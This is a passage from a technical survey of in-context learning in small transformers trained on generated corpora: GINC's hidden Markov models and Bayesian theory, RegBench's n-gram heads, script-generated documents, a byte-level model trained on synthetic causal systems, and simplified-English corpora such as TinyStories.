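The model must predict the output for the final input. Xie and colleagues counted only the most probable token under the right concept as correct, so an ideal predictor could score 100%. They tested example lengths of 3, 5, 8 and 10 tokens, with 0 to 64 examples per prompt and 2,500 prompts for each combination.

These prompts differ from the pretraining documents in what happens between examples. The entity usually stays the same after a backslash in a document, but changes to a new random one in a prompt. A prompt also returns to the same starting property after every backslash, which may be an unlikely transition under the prompt's concept.

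This mismatch seems milder than the one for real text. The transition matrices are weighted averages of permutations, so all ten properties are equally common in the long run, and about one token in ten of every document is a backslash. Unlike most web pages, a GINC document therefore already looks like a long series of short segments from a single concept, separated by delimiters.

### When the examples outweigh the joins

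Xie and colleagues assume that the trained model matches the distribution of the documents exactly. The probability it gives to an output then follows from the rules of probability alone. Writing θ for a concept, it is

```
p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt)
```

where the sum runs over all concepts. (They write an integral, which also covers a continuous range of concepts.) This is the posterior predictive distribution. Each concept makes its own prediction, and the formula weights the prediction by how probable the concept is in light of the prompt.

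Bayes' rule gives the weights. A concept's weight is proportional to its prior probability, which is its share of the pretraining documents, times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Let θ* be the concept that really generated the prompt. The weight of any other concept relative to θ* is

```
p(θ | prompt) / p(θ* | prompt) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] · exp(n · rₙ(θ))

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]
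```

Here n is the number of examples and rₙ is the average evidence per example in favour of the wrong concept. If rₙ converges to a negative number for every wrong concept, the exponentials shrink towards zero as examples accumulate, and only the prediction of θ* remains in the sum.

The textbook theorem for this kind of convergence doesn't apply here, because it typically requires independent observations or data drawn from the distribution the model assumes. A prompt meets neither condition, since every join between examples contains transitions that are rare in documents. Those transitions can be even rarer under the right concept than under a wrong one, in which case the join is evidence against the right concept.

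Xie and colleagues handle this by separating the evidence inside the examples from the evidence at the joins. Their distinguishability condition requires, for every wrong concept θ,

```
KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ  >  ε_start + ε_delim
```

KLⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the j-th token of an example. It is the average log ratio of the true token's probability under the prompt's own process to its probability under θ. The left side is therefore the evidence that one complete example gives against θ.

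The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from one join. The term ε_start accounts for how a prompt starts each example, and equals log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability that any given state comes first in a document under the right concept. The term ε_delim accounts for the delimiters, and grows when a wrong concept can make a delimiter much more probable than the right concept does.

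Their main theorem is that if the condition holds, the most probable output given the prompt becomes the correct one as the number of examples goes to infinity. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since its right side consists of worst-case limits. The theorem also needs some background assumptions. The most important is that the prompt's concept is among those in pretraining, and another limits how unusual the start of each example may be. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that GINC's fixed starting property may violate the latter assumption, but they found that in-context learning worked anyway.

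Longer examples help because each extra token adds a term to the left side of the condition and leaves the right side unchanged. Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that even when some concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, the error above the unavoidable minimum falls roughly in proportion to 1/k as the example length k grows, because concepts that are hard to tell apart make similar predictions.

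*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) restates the condition more simply. The divergence between any two tasks over one example must exceed log(1/(a·b)), where a is the lowest probability of emitting a delimiter and b is the lowest probability of moving to the starting state of a task. If both are 0.1, an example must on average raise the odds of the right task over any other by a factor of about 100.

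To see the effect of the joins, suppose there are two concepts and the right one has prior odds of 1 to 9. Each example is 4 times likelier under the right concept than under the wrong one, so without the effect of the joins, the odds after n examples are 4ⁿ to 9. Now suppose each join is twice as likely under the wrong concept. Each example and its join then multiply the odds by 4/2 = 2, so the odds after n examples are 2ⁿ to 9.

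| Examples | Probability of the right concept, harmless joins | Same, each join costing a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 18% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 4 | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The joins double the number of examples needed. If each join divided the odds of the right concept by 4, the odds would stay at 1 to 9 however many examples were added, and if it divided them by 5, every additional example would make the right concept less probable. Longer examples can reverse this. If doubling the length squares the evidence, each example favours the right concept by 16 to 1, and the odds would still grow by a factor of 3.2 per example when each join divides them by 5.

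Suppose the right concept gives "Polish" a probability of 90% and the wrong one gives it 10%. With two examples and harmless joins, the model should give "Polish" a probability of 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.1, or about 61%, compared with 18% with no examples.

The theorem describes how a perfect model of the corpus would behave. Han and colleagues object that Xie and colleagues do not explain how a transformer could carry out the inference. By their count, calculating it directly for n examples takes 2n successive matrix multiplications, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Only experiments can therefore show whether a trained network comes close to the ideal.

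### What models trained on GINC do

Xie and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on GINC, using the GPT-2 architecture, next-token prediction and five passes over the corpus. Each model took between 50 minutes and three hours to train, mostly on a single consumer graphics card. This speed is a large part of GINC's appeal, because a researcher can change the corpus and pretrain again within an afternoon.

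Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The following table gives the accuracy in percent with 64 examples of length 10, averaged over five training runs, with 95% intervals. The validation loss (the loss on documents outside the training set) is in brackets.

| Layers | Parameters | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 million | 60.2 ± 5.7 (1.50) | 67.4 ± 4.7 (1.59) | 92.8 ± 1.9 (1.45) |
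| 12 | 85 million | 81.2 ± 7.1 (1.33) | 84.6 ± 3.0 (1.42) | 98.4 ± 0.4 (1.28) |
| 16 | 115 million | 84.7 ± 3.4 (1.33) | 88.7 ± 1.6 (1.43) | 98.1 ± 0.5 (1.28) |

An LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads a sequence one token at a time, beat the transformers at every vocabulary size. This fits a remark in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) that transformers may learn some HMMs less well than recurrent networks do.

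The theory's most distinctive prediction is that longer examples help even when the extra input text carries no information about how inputs map to outputs. Xie and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on the last-word prediction test LAMBADA, using test passages of 200 to 300 characters. Accuracy was 69.8% with five demonstrations of the same length and 70.7% with five demonstrations of 500 to 600 characters. Repeating the five short demonstrations to fill the same space gave 69.6%, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the gain. Ten different short demonstrations gave 71.4%. The results match the prediction, but the differences are small, and Xie and colleagues gave no error margins for them.

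Accuracy on GINC does not rise with the number of demonstrations for every model. Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023), in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, trained a model similar to the HMMs that generated the data, except that each hidden state can emit only one token. With examples of length 8 or 10, its accuracy was about 97% with no demonstrations and stayed there up to 64. With examples of length 3, it fell from 53% with no demonstrations to 47% with 64.

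Demonstrations never helped this model much and sometimes hurt. When examples are long, the test input alone seems to contain enough evidence to identify the concept, so the transformers' accuracy may rise with more demonstrations partly because they use the test input inefficiently. The comparison is loose because Swaminathan and colleagues do not state which vocabulary size they used, but it suggests that good inference on GINC need not become more accurate with more demonstrations.

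### Order effects and the zero-shot dip

Models trained on GINC are also sensitive to the order of the examples in the prompt, as real language models are. Xie and colleagues drew ten sets of four examples and ran each set in all 24 orders. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set. The top of this range is close to the 39-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found between the best and worst order of four film reviews.

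They ran this test only on the four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50, their least accurate model. Newer real language models seem less sensitive to the order of examples, so a useful follow-up would be to test whether the spread on GINC shrinks in a larger or better-trained transformer.

It is also unclear whether the Bayesian account explains the spread. Han and colleagues list order sensitivity among the phenomena that no theory of the time took into account, including that of Xie and colleagues. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many examples, where order no longer affects the answer. In a short prompt, however, even exact inference on GINC should depend somewhat on order. In the documents, the entity usually stays the same across a backslash, so a predictor that has learned this should expect the test example to share its entity with the last demonstration. Because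 GINC's HMMs are known, a researcher could run exact inference and calculate how much of the spread comes from this order dependence, but Xie and colleagues report only the transformer's spread.

Accuracy can also fall below its zero-shot level when the prompt has only a few examples, then recover as more are added. Xie and colleagues found this with a modified corpus that had 12 concepts, a vocabulary of 100 and less random transitions. Each property matrix is a weighted average of 100 random permutations, and a temperature setting determines how evenly the weights are spread. They lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01, which gives a handful of permutations nearly all the weight, so each property has only a few likely successors.

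Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt distracts the model at first. This fits the distinguishability condition, since more predictable documents make the unnatural transitions where examples join even rarer. It also resembles Lin and Lee's early ascent, but that effect arises without joins, when inputs look typical of another task. The model's wrong answers on GINC might show which mechanism is responsible, but the paper does not analyse them.

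### Which parts of the corpus matter

Xie and colleagues controlled the whole corpus, so they could remove parts of it and retrain. They ran three such tests with the four-layer transformer and a vocabulary of 50.

When the pretraining documents all came from a single concept, accuracy no longer rose with the number of examples. The theory predicts this, because a model trained on only one concept has nothing to infer from the prompt.

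They next trained on random data that contained every possible transition between tokens, and in-context learning failed again. Seeing a wide variety of token pairs, including the odd pairs that occur at the joins between prompt examples, is therefore not enough. The documents must also have a hidden structure that stays fixed for long enough to be worth inferring.

Finally, they kept the original training data but took the prompts from five new random concepts. In-context learning failed here too, and Swaminathan and colleagues saw the same failure in their own model. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the prompt's concept was in pretraining. The result is still a serious limit on GINC as a testbed. Researchers rarely know whether a real model's pretraining included a given task, but GINC let them check, and the model could only use concepts from its pretraining.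 However, training on just five concepts put little pressure on the transformer to learn anything more general than how to tell those five apart.

When Xie and colleagues removed the rule that keeps the entity mostly constant, in-context learning still generally worked, though less well with the smallest vocabulary. In-context learning therefore seems to depend mainly on the fixed concept, and less on the steady subject matter that makes GINC documents look more like prose.

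### Does a larger model learn better at the same loss?

When Xie and colleagues compared transformers of different depths, the larger ones were more accurate in context "despite achieving the same pretraining loss". They conclude that size might improve in-context learning in some way that the loss does not capture. If true, this would matter well beyond GINC, because developers use the loss as their main guide during pretraining.

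The evidence for this is thin. The four-layer model has a much higher loss than the others, so its low accuracy isn't evidence about models with equal loss. Only the 12- and 16-layer models allow that comparison. With a vocabulary of 50, their losses are equal to two decimals, but the 16-layer model's accuracy interval (81.3 to 88.1) is entirely within the 12-layer model's (74.1 to 88.3). With a vocabulary of 150, the 12-layer model is slightly more accurate, and both are close to the maximum.

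The strongest evidence for the claim comes from the vocabulary of 100, where the 16-layer model leads by 4.1 points with a slightly higher loss. Even here the two intervals overlap a little, but combining them in the usual way gives a margin of about 3.4 points for the difference, so the lead is probably real in that setting. Depth may not be the cause, however, because Xie and colleagues lowered the learning rate on a fixed schedule for the 12-layer model, but for the 16-layer model they lowered it only when the validation loss stopped improving.

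Another, simpler explanation for the four-layer model's low accuracy is that it was not trained for long enough. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 1 to 16 layers on a new GINC corpus with a vocabulary of 50. When every model made five passes over the data, as in the original study, the smaller ones had not finished learning. Arora and colleagues then gave all the models about the same amount of computation, with 20 passes for the four-layer model and five for the 16-layer model. The four-layer model's validation loss fell from 1.355 to 1.333, close to the 16-layer model's 1.330. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also used 20 passes for a four-layer model on GINC.

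In the original study, the four-layer model's loss was 0.17 above that of the 16-layer model, a much larger gap than Arora and colleagues saw even with five passes. This suggests that the original four-layer model was far from fully trained, although losses on two randomly generated corpora are not directly comparable. Arora and colleagues measured the probability of the correct token and did not publish accuracy by depth, so it is unclear how much of the 24-point difference in accuracy would remain after longer training. The order test and the three tests of the corpus all used the same four-layer design with five passes, so they would be worth repeating with a fully trained model.

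Arora and colleagues' results do contain better evidence that models with similar loss can differ in in-context learning. Even after 40 passes, their two-layer model showed no in-context learning, while the three-layer model did, yet their validation losses were 1.348 and 1.341, respectively. This is evidence that the task requires a minimum depth, which is a narrower claim than that in-context learning improves steadily with model size.

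### What GINC has not tested

Xie and colleagues left several items on the checklist for testbeds untested. They did not look for a bias towards particular answers, although there is a clear reason to expect one in GINC, because a model should predict that the last demonstration's entity will continue. They stopped at 64 examples, so they did not test whether gains continue over hundreds, although the model's context window of 1,024 tokens would hold about 250 of the shortest examples. They also used only one kind of task, in which the answer is the next token of an HMM.

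The largest gap is that the GINC experiments never changed the labels in the demonstrations. In sentiment classification, an experimenter can change the small set of label names and keep the reviews the same. GINC has no such set, because its outputs are the most likely continuations of its inputs and can be almost any token in the vocabulary. The corpus as it stands is therefore of little use for studying how models respond to changed labels, the behaviour that has caused the most dispute in real models.

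The theory suggests that randomizing outputs should hurt accuracy less when examples are longer, because every token of an example gives evidence about the concept. In an example of length 10, nine tokens would still point to the right concept after the output was replaced with a random token, so accuracy should fall only a little. In an example of length 3, only two tokens would remain, so accuracy should fall more. A post from the Stanford AI Lab makes a related argument, citing Min and colleagues' random-label experiments as evidence for the Bayesian account. Han and colleagues, however, count robustness to random labels among the facts that most theories leave unexplained.

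Min and colleagues' result is weak evidence for the Bayesian account by itself. The account is compatible with a small drop in performance from random labels, but also with the large drops that Yoo and colleagues found on some datasets, depending on how much of the evidence the outputs carry. On GINC, a researcher could calculate the expected drop exactly for each example length and compare it with a transformer's actual drop. This would be a much stricter test than any on real text, where nobody knows the true probabilities.

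An experimenter could also swap two output tokens in every demonstration and see whether the model follows the swap. All five concepts share the table that links hidden states to tokens, so the swap would contradict the stable role each token had in pretraining. The failure on unseen concepts suggests that the model would not follow it, at least with only five concepts in training, because the altered rule would match none of them.

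In-context learning with arbitrary labels is even harder to explain as selecting a known concept. Swaminathan and colleagues tested a similar case by training a model on another artificial dataset, made up of 13 operations on lists and matrices, such as reversing a list. The test lists contained only tokens that had never appeared in training. Inferring the hidden states was not enough to identify the right operation, so they added a step called rebinding, which attaches a new token to a position in a pattern the model already knows. The model then completed 91% of the prompts correctly from a single worked example. To reproduce Pan and colleagues' result with abstract labels, a corpus like GINC would probably need concepts in which the same pattern appears with many different sets of tokens.

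## Generated corpora with richer structure than hidden Markov models

Transformers trained on GINC failed whenever a prompt followed a concept outside the five in their training data. Several groups have responded by generating data from more processes, or more complex ones, while keeping full control of the data.

The number of processes in the training data affects how well a model predicts new ones, even when each process is simple. Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a mixture of Markov chains, which have no hidden states, so the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. Models trained on only a few chains predicted those chains well but new chains badly. When the mixture had more than 64 chains, models with a moderate amount of training predicted new chains almost as well as the ones they were trained on.

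*In-context learning and Occam's razor* enlarges the HMM mixture in a similar way. Its HMMs have 20 hidden states and 50 symbols, and are built from a shared stock of parts. The generator picks a cycle through all the states, may reverse it or make it skip states, and adds some smaller cycles. It also builds the table linking states to symbols from shared pieces. Training covered 60,000 combinations of these choices, and the test used 13,728 others. However, the paper puts the number of distinct HMMs at about 12,000. If that figure is right, most of the "unseen" test HMMs could have had a duplicate in training.

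The paper describes this data as mimicking the statistics of natural language in simplified form, but does not measure how closely it matches real text. Its tests on the HMMs measure next-token loss, not few-shot accuracy.

### A new automaton for every sequence

Akyürek and colleagues avoided duplicates in their RegBench dataset by drawing a new process for each sequence and keeping the test processes separate. Each process is a probabilistic automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that each carry a symbol. The automaton produces a string by following arrows at random and emitting their symbols. The generator starts with 4 to 12 states, 4 to 18 symbols and up to four arrows out of each state. It then samples 10 to 20 strings of up to 50 symbols from one automaton and joins them into a single training sequence. A prediction counts as correct if the automaton allows that symbol next.

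The transformers solved this largely by counting which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the last few symbols, as an n-gram model does. For example, if a sequence contains "abc" twice and "abd" once and now ends in "ab", a 3-gram model gives "c" a probability of two thirds. In an eight-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, Akyürek and colleagues found two early heads that each attended to the previous position, and a later head that attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. The later head is an induction head that matches two symbols instead of one.

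Another comparison used the total variation distance between predictions over the first 100 tokens, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 away from a 3-gram model's and 0.36 away from the true automaton's. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only n-gram frequencies and learned how to weigh them. The transformer therefore behaved more like a model that predicts from n-gram counts than like one that had reconstructed the automaton, although its hidden layers contained some information about the automaton's current state.

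Akyürek and colleagues then tested fixed n-gram heads on real text by building them into language models with 340 million parameters and training the models on 7 billion tokens of the SlimPajama corpus. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens. The RetNet and GLA architectures replace ordinary attention with a recurrent form that takes less compute.

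| Architecture | Accuracy on RegBench | Perplexity on text | Perplexity with n-gram heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 16.96 | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 80.0% | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 52.6% | 15.65 | 15.24 |

The heads improved all three models. Matching longer patterns mattered too, since GLA's perplexity fell by 0.41 with them but by only 0.11 when the heads matched a single symbol. A mechanism discovered in a testbed thus improved models of real text, which has happened with few testbeds. The gain doesn't show that ordinary language models already rely on such heads. Akyürek and colleagues take it as a sign that models of this size are bad at learning them from text.

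A ranking of architectures on one of these corpora is weak evidence of how they would rank on other data. In the table, the order of the three models on RegBench is reversed on text, where GLA was the best and the transformer the worst. Rankings also differ between generated corpora. Transformers beat every recurrent model on RegBench, but lost to an LSTM on GINC and to Mamba, a newer recurrent design, on the HMMs of *In-context learning and Occam's razor*.

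### Documents written by small programs

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, argue that applying one operation to a series of different things is what matters most for few-shot learning. Ordinary text often does this, as when an article lists countries with their capitals, but an automaton has no way to express it. Hahn and Goyal point out that GINC implicitly assumes something similar, because its documents keep to one concept while moving from entity to entity. Their own corpus makes repetition an explicit operation that can be combined with others.

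They start with a small world of 30 objects and 10 functions, each of which maps objects to objects. A random grammar writes a short script for every document, and the document is the script's output. A script might look like this:

```
for ten random objects x:
    find y such that y = f3(x)
    find z such that z = f7(y)
    print x z
```

Hahn and Goyal prove a limit on the errors of an ideal predictor for text of this kind. Over all the examples in a prompt, the expected number of errors is at most proportional to

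```
R + D
```

where D is the number of grammar rules needed to express the task and R measures how much more complex it is to repeat an operation than to perform it once. If R stays constant as the prompt grows, so does the limit on total errors, and the error rate must shrink. With a limit of six errors, for example, the average error rate over 60 examples is at most 10%. The theorem gives no guarantee for a plain context-free grammar, the textbook model of nested phrases, because such a grammar can't repeat an operation on different objects and R is infinite.

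To test this, they generated four corpora of 500 million tokens from the same world and trained transformers with up to 85 million parameters on each. With 14 examples in the prompt, a model trained on five GINC-style HMMs could not do the test tasks. This fits GINC's failure on unseen concepts, since the tasks did not correspond to any of the five HMMs. A model trained on lists of inputs and outputs learned only to apply a single function. Drawing new HMMs for every document gave above-chance accuracy on some harder tasks. Only the scripts gave above-chance accuracy on every group of tasks, and near-perfect accuracy on the simplest.

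Removing either loops or the ability to introduce new variables from the scripts made in-context learning impossible, while removing if-then conditions did no visible harm. Loops also make the documents look like few-shot prompts, so the mismatch between training documents and prompts is smaller than the one real models have to overcome. Hahn and Goyal acknowledge that their documents repeat themselves more than natural language does, but when they removed every document that contained a valid test prompt with four or more examples, under 0.02% of the total, the results hardly changed.

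Their results match those of real models most closely on worked reasoning. When a task required applying two functions in turn that had never appeared in the same script, even the largest model failed to give the answer directly. The smallest model succeeded when the demonstrations showed the intermediate result before the answer. Showing it after the answer helped less, and only in larger models. When they gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 similar puzzles about rearranging strings, it also did better with the intermediate result first.

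Hahn and Goyal also included a labelled task, in which each demonstration showed two objects and one of two labels indicating which of two functions linked the objects. The labels were arbitrary and changed from prompt to prompt, much like Pan and colleagues' abstract labels. The models scored above chance, but this was among the hardest tasks, and text-davinci-003 did better on the string version of the task. Hahn and Goyal did not try random or flipped labels.

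### The Prior-Fitted Language Model

None of these corpora looks like written text. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) aimed to generate data that shares the statistics of text but contains no text. They trained the 300-million-parameter Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM) on 150 billion bytes of this data. A byte is one of 256 values, and computers store all text as bytes, so the same model can process both generated sequences and any written language.

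Each training sequence comes from a new structural causal model, a network of variables in which equations determine each variable from some of the others. The generator works as follows:

1. Choose the number of variables, from 8 to 32. Each holds a value between −1 and 1.
2. Give every variable two to eight randomly chosen parents, whose values determine its next value.
3. Give every variable a random rule for combining its parents' values. The rule may be linear, polynomial, a sum of waves, a small neural network, a decision tree or a step function.
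4. Set a noise level for the whole system.
5. Give every variable an update rate. Most change at each step, but some change only every second, fourth or eighth step, and a few as rarely as every 64th.
6. Pick starting values and run the system, producing one byte per step.

When a variable updates, its new value is

```
clip( σ( f(parents) ) + noise )
```

where f is the rule from step 3, σ is a randomly chosen function such as tanh, and "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −1 to 1. To produce a byte, the generator looks only at the signs of the first eight variables. Suppose they are 0.3, −0.7, 0.1, 0.9, −0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.1. Writing 1 for positive and 0 for negative gives 10110010, which is byte number 178.

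The exact values and any further variables stay hidden. Earlier bytes contain clues about them, so a longer context improves prediction. Some of these clues stay useful for a long time because some of the variables change slowly.

As with GINC, predicting well requires inferring the hidden process, but PFLM is never trained on the same process twice, so it cannot predict well by memorising a few. Training began with sequences of about a thousand bytes and ended with sequences of about a million.

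### Measuring how close generated data is to text

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compared their generator with Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, taking 500 sequences of 4,096 bytes from each source. Four of their measures reduce a sequence to a single number.

Byte entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a byte when only the frequency of each value is known. It reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally common. Compressibility is how much the program gzip can shrink the sequence. The Zipf exponent, calculated here for pairs of adjacent bytes, measures how steeply frequency falls from common pairs to rare ones. With an exponent of 1, the tenth most common pair is a tenth as frequent as the most common. The fourth measure is how many of the 256 values appear at all.

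Samples from the generator fell within the range of the six languages on all four measures. Samples from a random HMM did not, because they were nearly uniform bytes, with an entropy of about 8, almost no compressibility and all 256 values in use. That comparison applies to an HMM with randomly drawn probabilities, and deliberately chosen ones could give more text-like frequencies. It also doesn't cover GINC, whose HMMs are designed more deliberately and have a much smaller vocabulary.

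Two further measures concern order. One is the uncertainty about the next byte given the bytes just before it. In both text and generated data, this fell from about 5 bits with no context to under 1 bit with seven bytes of context. The other is mutual information, the number of bits that one byte reveals about another at a given distance. In text, this fell from about 2 bits for neighbours to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at 512 bytes, and the generated data followed a similar curve. When every variable updated at every step, long-range mutual information dropped by 18%, while the four single-number measures stayed the same.

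These two curves are probably less informative than they look because the sequences are short. In 4,096 bytes of text, most eight-byte strings occur only once, so a simple estimate of the remaining uncertainty falls towards zero regardless of the source. Short samples also inflate simple estimates of mutual information.

A larger problem is that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich took these measurements with the generator settings that best matched text, but trained PFLM with different settings, which they chose because the resulting models transferred better to natural language. So the published match does not describe PFLM's training data, and it can't show that resembling text made the model work. Choosing the settings this way also let some information about real language into the design, although no text changed the model's weights.

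### Predicting Wikipedia after a million bytes

PFLM then processed Wikipedia articles with its weights fixed. At the start, its loss was about 8 bits per byte, no better than guessing. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, its loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. Part of the difference between languages comes from how computers store them. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three, so the same loss per byte can mean a very different loss per character.

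At that point, all of PFLM's information about English spelling and vocabulary came from its context, which is an extreme case of in-context learning in the broad sense. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich note that its predictions are still worse than those of modern language models trained on trillions of tokens.

A program that only counts patterns would also improve as it read more Wikipedia, so this improvement alone does not show how sophisticated PFLM's learning is. Comparisons with compression programs help show that. The paper gives none for the Wikipedia text, but PFLM beat gzip and the stronger PPMd on six other kinds of data. On source code it used 1.54 bits per byte, against PPMd's 1.82. On DNA its lead was small, at 1.94 against 1.99 for a simple count of adjacent pairs. PFLM also learned to predict the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, a string of binary digits in which short-range statistics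 are useless, so it can do more than count short patterns.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained transformers on the output of randomly initialised neural networks and tested them on real data, including natural language and code. The transformers predicted this data better than chance, and larger models did better. This earlier result qualifies Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's belief that they are the first to get in-context prediction of natural language from a model trained only on constructed, non-linguistic data. Bloem's sequences were only 512 characters long, so PFLM's main advance is that it can use more context. Bloem also did not tune the generator to resemble text, which is another reason to doubt that the resemblance is essential.

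Other researchers have trained models on generated data before training them on text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a common rule, worked better for this first stage than text did. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that such benefits shrink as the amount of real text grows. Even with only 100 million unique tokens of text, training on them several times beat every synthetic curriculum it tested. Generated data seems to teach something that text also teaches, so it adds little when there is enough text.

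### Lower loss on text without few-shot learning

In one comparison of generated corpora, how well models predicted text did not match how well they learned from demonstrations. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write small computer programs and another to predict the programs' output. The first model earned rewards for programs that extended what the second was already learning. The paper compared the second model with one trained on text from context-free grammars. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

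The grammar-trained model predicted real text and code better, but the self-play model was better at learning tasks from worked examples in the context. The self-play model improved on all six tasks tested, including reversing a string and adding two numbers. The grammar-trained model did well only at recalling which items were paired, and transferred weakly to the other five tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from Hahn and Goyal's theorem, since context-free grammars cannot repeat an operation on new objects.

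PFLM's low loss on Wikipedia therefore doesn't show whether it can learn from a few examples. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tested it on labeled tasks, but only with numerals. In one task, each example had two three-digit numbers and a label indicating whether the second was larger. After 8,192 examples, PFLM was right 97% of the time when the smaller number was half the larger, and 68% when it was 14/15 of the larger. In the other task, PFLM judged whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the sum got closer to the third number. Every test used at least 128 examples, more than GPT-3 typically received.

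They tested no labelled text tasks, such as sentiment or topic classification, and did not try random or flipped labels. They also trained only one model size, so their results don't show whether larger models gain more from demonstrations.

The weights are public, so others could fill some of these gaps. An experimenter could give PFLM several hundred thousand bytes of English, followed by film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative". The model would have learned the usual meanings of those two words only from the English in its context. The experimenter could therefore edit that text to vary how firmly the model had learned a label's usual meaning before flipping the label, which is very hard to do with a model that learned English during pretraining.

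## Training small models on simplified natural language

Researchers can keep real words and grammar in the training data, unlike in PFLM, but narrow the range of things the text describes. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research made the case for this approach in *TinyStories*. At the time, models with about 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few coherent words, even after long training. Eldan and Li wondered whether the breadth of the training text was the cause. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn English and also store a huge number of facts, which may be too much for a small model.

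Xie and colleagues similarly argued for GINC that even a small model is large relative to a simple enough corpus. But GINC's tokens have no meaning, whereas a word like "happy" in simplified English has a stable meaning that the model learns in pretraining. An experimenter could therefore use "happy" as a label and then flip the labels, so that "happy" marks sad examples.

The best-controlled evidence that narrower text frees up capacity comes from larger models. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller et al., 2026) compared models trained on web text filtered to US elementary-school level with matching models trained on unfiltered text. At 600 million parameters, the model trained on filtered text was better at elementary-school maths, perhaps because it had no algebra or calculus to store. The advantage disappeared at larger sizes.

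### Stories in a three-year-old's vocabulary

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write very similar stories when given the same request repeatedly. To vary the corpus, Eldan and Li drew up a list of about 1,500 basic words and required each story to include a random noun, verb and adjective from it, such as "thunder", "decorate" and "ancient". Each request also specified random features, such as a dialogue or a bad ending. *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai, 2025) gives the corpus size as 472 million tokens.

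Eldan and Li trained transformers with 1 million to about 80 million parameters on these stories. Models of up to 35 million parameters took at most 30 hours to train on a single graphics card. To test the models, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, most of which broke off mid-sentence, and generated ten endings for each. GPT-4 then graded every ending out of 10 for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

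| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| 2.5 million | 7.23 | 5.97 | 7.10 |
| 8.3 million | 7.72 | 6.54 | 8.02 |
| 28 million | 8.34 | 6.85 | 8.95 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 6.43 | 4.30 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 8.21 | 9.93 |

The 8.3-million-parameter model beat a GPT-2 almost a hundred times its size on all three scores. The test favours the smaller model, since the openings resemble its training stories and GPT-2 learned from much more varied text. Still, the scores show that a model does not need hundreds of millions of parameters to write fluent, consistent prose if the subject matter is narrow enough.

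Some of the prompts tested whether a model keeps track of what it has read. In one, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag and gives the apple to Jack. The prompt stops mid-sentence, as she reaches into the bag again and takes something out. The eight-layer model with 8.3 million parameters continued with "out the carrot", while a one-layer model with 21 million parameters continued with "out the apple". Such tracking is in-context learning in the broad sense. It seemed to depend mostly on depth, while knowledge of facts depended more on the width of the layers.

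Eldan and Li also made a version of the corpus in which each story comes after instructions, such as a list of words to include or a short summary of the plot. They trained a 33-million-parameter model on this version after removing every case that combined a word list with a summary. In the example they give, the model followed both kinds of instruction at once. However, every training document consisted of instructions followed by a story, so the model was trained directly on the skill they tested, much as in the regression task.

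TinyStories does not test few-shot prompting, so it has no result on learning from demonstrations. It does examine the attention heads of a one-layer model, where some heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back and others to characters or objects in the story. With only one layer, the model could not have formed induction heads.

### Web text in a child's vocabulary

In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) obtained simplified text by filtering an existing corpus instead of generating it with a large model. They started with SlimPajama, which Akyürek and colleagues used to test n-gram heads, and a list of 21,036 words found in transcripts of speech to children.

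Their filter works through a document and collects text into chunks. Numbers and symbols always pass, and up to 1.5% of a chunk's tokens may be words outside the list. A chunk of 200 tokens can therefore contain three unlisted words. A fourth would end the chunk, and the next chunk would start at the following sentence. The filter produced a corpus of 22 billion tokens, with a minimum chunk length of 32 tokens, and a separate corpus of 2.1 billion tokens, with a minimum of 100.

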